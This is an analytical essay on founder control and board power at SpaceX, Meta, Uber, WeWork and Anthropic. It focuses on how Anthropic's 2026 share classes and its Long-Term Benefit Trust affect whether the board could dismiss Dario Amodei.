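Musk's job has stronger protection than Zuckerberg's. The blog post *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause under which nobody can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman without the approval of a majority of the voting power of the Class B stock, voting separately. Musk holds about 91.6% of that stock. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, describes his removal as effectively a vote by Musk himself.

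The SpaceX clause takes away the board's power to dismiss the chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, called it "not common" and noted that boards usually keep that formal authority, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, who would have to reverse the decision in public to return. Before he did, they could explain themselves to staff, investors and regulators, and a temporary successor could halt a project. Musk would remain SpaceX's chief executive even if every other director voted to dismiss him.

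The other directors could not easily work around the clause by cutting Musk's authority while leaving him the title. Class B holders elect a majority of the board as long as any Class B shares exist, and Musk can remove those directors or fill their seats. As long as he has more than half of the overall vote, he can choose the rest of the board too. As a controlled company, SpaceX also planned to rely on an exemption that lets a non-independent director sit on the committee that nominates directors and sets pay.

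The requirement for a separate Class B vote could protect Musk long after he had sold most of his stock. Other people hold about 480 million Class B shares. If the shares he sold became ordinary ones, he could keep a majority of the class with slightly more than 480 million, which is less than 4% of the company's shares. If he also sold all his Class A stock, he would have only about 22% of the overall vote, but nobody could remove him without his consent. For investors who expect a founder to lose control as his stake shrinks, this clause matters more than the 82.3%.

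Musk can already vote two grants of SpaceX shares that he has not yet earned. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion Class B shares that he can keep only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. In March he received another 302 million, which depend partly on building data centers away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Without these shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes. Both grants also require him to remain employed by SpaceX, which gives him a financial reason to stay.

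A regulator might still force Musk out of a post. In 2018 he gave up the chair of Tesla for at least three years to settle a case that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had brought over his tweets, but he remained chief executive.

### What Texas law changes

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas on 14 February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package at Tesla. Delaware also lets a charter limit the board's authority, so the move is probably not why Musk is so hard to dismiss. The judge who rejected Ken Moelis's vetoes accepted that most of them would have been valid in a charter, so SpaceX could perhaps have written a similar clause in Delaware.

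The choice of state matters more for anyone who wants to challenge Musk in court. According to To Vima, a Greek newspaper, SpaceX has combined its supervoting stock with Texas corporate law, mandatory arbitration and stricter rules on shareholder proposals. A 2025 Texas statute lets a listed company set a minimum holding of up to 3% of its shares for stockholders who want to sue on its behalf. At the offering price, 3% of SpaceX was worth about $53 billion. Delaware sets no minimum for ordinary suits of this kind, and its minimum for suing a listed PBC over how it balances its interests is at most $2 million in shares.

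Arbitration would also make disputes less public. Much of what the public knows about Sam Altman's dismissal comes from depositions and testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If a SpaceX investor accused the directors of failing to supervise Musk, a private arbitrator would hear the claim, and other investors might learn little about the evidence. Stricter rules on shareholder proposals could also prevent symbolic votes like the one Meta's investors hold every year.

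### The arguments for and against founder control

Defenders of supervoting stock argue that it lets a founder plan further ahead than investors would otherwise allow. Meta's board gives this as its reason for keeping the structure. In 2025 Meta spent about $21 billion, 18% of its costs and expenses, on Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. A chief executive without a majority of the votes might have faced a campaign to cut that spending. Zuckerberg, who has a majority, can ignore such campaigns and spend on AI for years before it makes a profit.

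The same protection could help with safety at an AI developer. Zuckerberg could delay a lucrative model because he thought it dangerous, and no group of investors could remove him for it, even without a trust like Anthropic's.

But nobody could make him delay it either. A founder who cares more about winning the race than about safety has the same protection, and so does one whose judgment gets worse with age. Founder control makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's character, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures at least give someone else the legal right to object and act on the objection. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell a farsighted bet from an expensive mistake until years later, and the founder may make more such mistakes in the meantime.

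Investors also object that founder control is unfair to other shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in May that investment officials, in a letter about SpaceX's structure, had called one vote per share the "hallmark of sound corporate governance". They argued that stockholders bear most of the economic risk while Musk denies them a say in how the company is run. Musk bears much of that risk himself, since his shares, including those he has not yet earned, are about 46% of the total. The complaint fits Meta better, where shareholders other than Zuckerberg own more than 86% of the stock but have 39% of the votes.

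Buyers of SpaceX shares could reasonably answer a complaint about unfairness between investors by saying that they knew the terms in the prospectus. That does not address the concern about safety, because the people whom a dangerous AI model might harm did not agree to those terms.

### What the returns do and do not show

Founder control has become more common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports findings from Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor whose records of US stock market listings go back to 1980. Ritter found that 41% of the companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Anthropic joined the companies with multiple share classes in the autumn of 2026, with a Class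 F share that gives its co-founders' company 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Ritter also found that technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The difference counts against the simple claim that investors lose money when they give up their votes.

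Supervoting stock may not have caused the better returns Ritter found. A founder with an exceptional company can demand ten votes a share and still find buyers, while one with a mediocre company may have to accept one vote a share. If so, the dual-class companies would have done better under either arrangement. A few very successful companies could also account for much of the average. Ritter also measured only three years of returns. Meta listed in 2012, so any harm from being unable to replace Zuckerberg would mostly fall outside that period.

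Returns also don't show whether boards keep failing founders longer when those founders hold supervoting stock. Researchers could test this by comparing companies whose profits or share prices fell by similar amounts and checking whether those with supervoting stock then dismissed fewer chief executives. If supervoting stock protects founders, poor results should raise the chance of dismissal much less at these companies than at companies with a single class of stock. The test might not count founders who resign under pressure, as happened in two of the best-known departures of powerful founders.

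### Uber and WeWork: founders who had the votes and left

Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after months of scandals, including complaints of sexual harassment at the company. Five of Uber's largest investors, among them the venture capital firm Benchmark, had sent him a letter demanding that he resign. They held about 40% of the votes, too few to force him out. But Uber relied on private investors to cover billions of dollars in losses, and he gave in within a day or so.

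After the investors' letter forced him out as chief executive, Kalanick kept his board seat and a right to appoint directors. In September 2017 he used that right to fill two empty seats without consulting the rest of the board. The board responded within days by agreeing to replace supervoting stock with one vote per share, as part of a deal in which SoftBank would buy a large stake. The deal closed in January 2018 and reduced Kalanick's voting power.

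Adam Neumann had even more votes per share at WeWork, which rented out office space. His supervoting shares carried 20 votes each when the company filed to go public in August 2019. Investors disliked both the losses and his control, and in September he offered to cut the votes to ten a share. This did not satisfy them, and WeWork postponed the listing. The company had been counting on the proceeds and on $6 billion in loans that depended on the listing. On 24 September Neumann agreed to step down as chief executive and reduce his votes to three a share.

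Neumann could have used his votes to remove the directors who wanted him to leave, but he would then have controlled a company that was running out of cash. SoftBank, already WeWork's largest investor, rescued it in October and took control. It also agreed to let Neumann sell up to about $970 million of his shares and to pay him a $185 million consulting fee. His votes probably increased the amount he was offered to leave, though they did not keep him in his job.

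In these cases, as in Altman's dismissal, the side with the stronger legal position gave way because it could not run the company on its own. Kalanick and Neumann had enough legal power to resist, but gave up their jobs because investors could refuse to provide money. At OpenAI, the directors had the legal power to keep Altman out and let him return because staff and Microsoft could leave.

Meta is much less exposed to pressure from investors. It made $83.3 billion in operating profit in 2025, so Zuckerberg can pay for a great deal of AI research without asking them for money. Investors can sell their shares, which would lower the share price and make Meta's stock less attractive to recruits, but they cannot cut off the company's income. Senior researchers would probably be his most dangerous opponents, since his 60.8% of the votes does not stop them from joining a competitor.

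SpaceX spends more than it earns. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $10.1 billion on equipment and facilities, including $7.7 billion for AI. The listing raised about $86 billion before fees, enough to cover that spending for a little over two years. SpaceX also had a $20 billion loan due in September 2027. If Musk has to raise money again, lenders and new investors could ask for limits on his control, as SoftBank did at Uber.

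Anthropic, one of SpaceX's largest customers, also has some leverage. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, or $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic has no vote on who runs SpaceX, but it could take away a large part of SpaceX's income within one quarter. SpaceX could do comparable damage to Anthropic by withdrawing the computing power.

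## Autumn 2026: Anthropic lists its shares and its founders gain votes

Anthropic's founders had no supervoting stock until the company listed its shares in November 2026. The listing gave them 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the directors. Dario Amodei and his co-founders can therefore replace only the directors whom the trust does not choose. This gives Amodei less protection from dismissal than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta, where Zuckerberg can replace the whole board if it dismisses him.

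Investors bought the shares despite the founders' votes. As of 17 November, the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and a day later Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million at $83. Trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November. At the closing, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks handling the sale had also used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion. This is weak evidence that investors like the governance, since those who expect profits to grow quickly may accept almost any voting terms.

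### The five share classes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before pricing, describes five classes of common stock, three of which carry votes but no claim on profits. The table also includes details from Lichtenberg and Rijo on when each class ends.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% on general matters | Full | No end date, and not convertible |
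| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None | The holder loses it on joining a competitor |
| F | The founders' company (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | None | When fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the company for 90 days |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
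| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the authorized directors | None | No end date |

Seven co-founders belong to the Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that Mann is not one of them, though Anthropic says it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

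Issuing new stock cannot dilute the Class F share, and founders who give away their other shares keep the same say over it. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still help to direct the controlling vote. By contrast, Zuckerberg could sell only about a third of his stock before losing his voting majority at Meta.

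The founders' Class A shares, which total nearly 1.7 billion, or about a tenth of the company, also carry votes. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under irrevocable proxies, which Rijo found among the exhibits to the October filing. If those proxies belong to the chief executive's office rather than to Amodei personally, dismissing him would transfer the votes to his successor.

### When the founders disagree or leave

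If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes support a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. The Class A holders therefore decide the outcome when the founders are deadlocked, but otherwise cannot win against them.

Deadlocks should be rare while all seven founders remain. If each has one vote and the question is yes or no, one side will have at least four votes unless somebody abstains. Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, would need votes from two of the other five founders to direct the share. Once a founder leaves, a 3–3 split becomes possible. The Founder LLC's own agreement determines whether a founder who loses his job keeps his place in it, which could decide a close vote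 about Amodei.

The Class F share lapses only after at least five of the seven founders have gone, so it could last for decades. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but could not replace all of those directors at once. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Reuters notes that large US companies have mostly moved toward electing every director each year.

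A staggered board usually protects a company from a buyer who could otherwise win most of the seats at one meeting. At Anthropic, a buyer of ordinary stock could not win most of the seats anyway while the trust fills four of the seven. The staggered terms would matter much more if the trust lost that power.

### Dismissing Amodei after the listing

If all seven seats were full and the trust's four directors voted to dismiss Amodei, the motion would pass 4–3 even if the three directors elected by the founders' votes, including Amodei and his sister, opposed it. Under Delaware's default rules, four directors are also a quorum, so the other three could not block the vote by staying away. Anthropic's charter or bylaws could require a larger majority, as OpenAI's bylaws do, and the trust's directors would then need support from the directors the founders elected.

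Even under the default rules, if the other three directors back Amodei, the trust's four directors can remove him only if they all vote to do so. If one of them sides with him, he wins 4–3. If one is absent, or if the trust has left a seat empty as it did for much of 2026, the vote is 3–3 and he stays.

Anthropic's tie-breaking clause, as loops described it before the listing, would not change this, because it does not apply when the chief executive has a conflict of interest. If the clause survived the listing, it would matter more after a removal. The second vote comes with the job, so it would pass from Amodei to a successor who sat on the board.

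If the board fired Amodei as chief executive, he would keep his board seat. Only a majority of the founders, or Class A holders if the founders were deadlocked, could vote him off. He would still receive notice of board meetings and could vote against his successor's plans. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman from the board when they fired him, so they could then deliberate without him. Anthropic's directors might have to form a committee to deliberate without Amodei.

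The next question for Amodei's supporters would be whom they could replace.

| Who acts | Directors they can replace | How soon | Could it reinstate Amodei? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees | The trust's four | Possibly the same day | Yes, by replacing one of the four |
| The founders | The other three | Possibly the same day | No, because those three already support him |
| Class A holders alone | None, unless the founders are deadlocked | Probably the next annual meeting | No |
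| Founders and employees, if they can override the trust | Possibly all seven | After both groups vote | Yes |

"Possibly the same day" assumes that the trust and the founders can act by written consent. If the charter rules that out, they need a stockholder meeting.

If the board dismissed Amodei, the quickest way to reinstate him would be through the trustees. By late October the trust had four trustees and one vacancy. If decisions require a majority of those in office, three trustees could reverse the dismissal by replacing a director, while a 2–2 split would leave it in force. Amodei's supporters would need to persuade three people who own no shares in the company, whereas Altman's supporters in 2023 had to win over the directors themselves.

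At an ordinary company, a majority stockholder can also enlarge the board and fill the new seats. The trust's right to a majority of the authorized seats is a good defense against this, but only if the trustees act promptly. If the founders enlarged the board from seven seats to eleven, the trust would be entitled to six and the founders to five. But if the founders filled their two new seats at once and the trustees took a month to fill theirs, the founders' directors would outnumber the trust's 5–4 during that month and could reinstate Amodei. The charter may, however, stop stockholders from changing the size of the board.

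### Money and staff

Anthropic's directors would be less exposed to a sudden loss of funding than OpenAI's were. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and an accompanying private share sale. Google bought about $10 billion of stock, which reduced the further financing that Anthropic could request from it, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets. If dismissing the chief executive hurt sales, Anthropic might therefore lose up to $10 billion of Google's funding, less than a tenth of what it had just raised.

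Suppliers of computing power could do more damage. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and some of the suppliers are now stockholders too. Broadcom, which has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for chips, bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November. These purchases don't give suppliers a say over the chief executive, but directors planning a dismissal would be wise to speak to them first, which OpenAI's directors failed to do with Microsoft.

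Staff could still threaten to leave, and the listing gives them a share price to cite. Each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper for every 10% that the shares fell from the offer price, and employees would lose in proportion to their holdings. Anthropic's staff would know how a dismissal had affected the value of their shares as soon as the market opened, whereas OpenAI's staff could only guess how Altman's dismissal had affected the value of their units.

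### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

The trust's designers intended from the start to let a large enough supermajority of stockholders override it, as Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023. Before the listing, commentators treated this as the investors' power. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch" in a June article about Fried and Reiter's paper on mission-minded boards. Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's and called this power the key difference.

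The Class F share probably changed who can override the trust. If an override needs 85% of the ordinary votes, the higher threshold in Anthropic's earlier charter, investors could no longer override the trust without the founders, because Class A holders have at most 49.9%. The founders could not do it alone either, since they would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of all Class A votes. Some of these would come from their own Class A shares, and the rest would have to come from employees and outside investors.

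Mowshowitz read the October filing closely and concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust, which would leave outside investors with no part in the decision. Class E stock makes his reading plausible. It pays nothing and carries votes on only a few matters, so Anthropic would have had little reason to create it unless some of those matters were important, and the future of the trust is an obvious candidate.

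If an override requires the consent of Class F and Class E, Mowshowitz is right. If it requires 85% of ordinary votes, he is right only if founders and employees together hold about 70% of Class A, which seems unlikely after so many rounds of outside investment. The cover of Anthropic's filing is too brief to settle which rule applies. The binding terms are in the charter and the trust agreement, which Anthropic filed as an exhibit in October.

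On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's employees could revolt by voting with the founders to end the trust's power. OpenAI's employees had no such vote, and its directors were legally free to ignore their letter. If the trust's four seats then became ordinary seats, the Class F share's 50.1% would be enough to fill them, and the new board could reinstate Amodei. The seven founders would then jointly control Anthropic, much as Zuckerberg controls Meta.

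This route has two safeguards. The founders would have to agree, so a chief executive who had lost his co-founders' confidence could not use it. Holding a vote of a large workforce would also probably take weeks, and the dismissal would stand until then. Employees would have a reason to stay for the vote, because they forfeit their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

But the trust's directors might not try to dismiss a chief executive if they know they could be overridden. Zach Stein-Perlman made this argument in 2024 about overrides by a supermajority of stockholders, and it is stronger if everyone who can override the trust founded the company or works there.

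Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. It told investors it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. If the share went to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That protection is fairly weak, because only stockholders can sue over how the company balances its aims, and whoever held the share could replace most of the directors.

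### What public stockholders can do

Public stockholders can vote on ordinary matters, but the founders can outvote them by voting together. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its filing that public stockholders' votes will usually not affect the result. They have no vote on the trust's four directors. Investors also seem to have lost their one guaranteed board seat. Preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi before the listing, but the founders' majority now decides every seat that the trust does not fill.

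The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic balances profit against its public benefit. The minimum holding for such a suit fell from about $19 billion, at the May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A large pension fund could easily meet the new minimum, but it still could not expect a judge to dismiss Amodei or reinstate him.

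US securities rules would also require Anthropic, as a listed company, to disclose a chief executive's dismissal within four business days, and people who traded on a misleading explanation could sue. Anthropic's directors would therefore have to choose their words more carefully than OpenAI's did when they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid".

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL attributes this to the trust's power over the board, so the status should outlast the Class F share. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and directors who are not independent can help choose nominees and set executive pay. It must still have an independent audit committee.

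Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Her membership probably has little effect on who sits on the board, because the trust chooses four directors and the founders can elect the other three whatever the committee recommends. It matters more if the committee also handles conflicts of interest or reviews how the board works, as many such committees do. A complaint that the chief executive had misled the directors could then go to a committee that includes his sister.

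Complaints about dangerous models have a better route because they can go to three directors chosen by the trust, whom the founders cannot remove as long as the trust keeps its power. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell were the two members of the board's safety and risk committee in October. Reed Hastings was the lead independent director.

### The case for the founders and the doubts about the trust

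Anthropic's filing describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The plan to give them extra votes had leaked before the filing. Two people familiar with it said it was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. There is a reasonable case for this, because without the Class F share, investors who wanted faster growth could have elected three of the seven directors and would then have needed only one of the trust's four directors to agree with them.

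*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, an unsigned newsletter article (Popular AI, 2026), accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that a small group's views on safety, access and acceptable uses may shape Claude for years. This is a fair objection to the founders' power over ordinary votes, though the trust is supposed to address it. Protecting long-term research justifies shielding the founders from investors, but it is a much weaker justification for letting them overrule the trust, whose members have no financial reason to put profit first.

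Commentators disagree about whether the founders or the trust has more power. Wise (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO Live* that no one would be able to outvote Amodei and the six other founders. That is true of general stockholder votes, but on the board the trust's four directors can outvote the other three. Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. He may well be right in practice, since part-time directors seldom confront the managers of a successful company, although they kept the legal power to do so after the listing.

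How likely the board is to use its power to remove the chief executive, Dario Amodei, depends partly on the trustees. Anthropic stresses that they are independent of management and investors. Critics can point to Amodei's say in choosing trustees and to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from trustee to a senior job at the company. Neither shows that a trustee has favored Amodei, but there is also no example of the trustees acting against him.

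Kahn expected the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement. Trustees who own no stock lose no money when the price falls, but stockholders could publicly blame them for a dismissal that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's directors faced similar anger from a much smaller group of investors.

The breadth of the public benefit also raises doubt. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly, which leaves the directors to decide what is responsible. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) makes the commitment more specific with five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety, strengthening democracy and spreading prosperity. In its foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

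The goals can still conflict. A director who thought Amodei was releasing models too quickly could cite the goal on safety, and a colleague could defend him by citing the goal on prosperity. The company also defines success and assesses its own progress. The trust contributes a closing commentary to the report, which the company plans to publish every year, so the trustees can regularly express doubts in public without removing anyone. A critical commentary would be good evidence of their independence.

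Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a Lawfare podcast with Roberto Tallarita, presents the filing as an experiment in corporate governance. In 2023, the trust's designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". It is no longer modest in scale, since Reuters expected the company to be worth $1.5 trillion. Its central feature is a board majority that answers to people with no stake in the company, and this arrangement has never faced a public dispute over the chief executive.

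Anthropic's stated strategy could make such a dispute harder to start. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If the board has accepted that plan, directors could still dismiss Amodei for hiding a failed safety test or lying to them. They would find it much harder to dismiss him for moving too fast, because he could answer that he was following the plan the company had given its investors.
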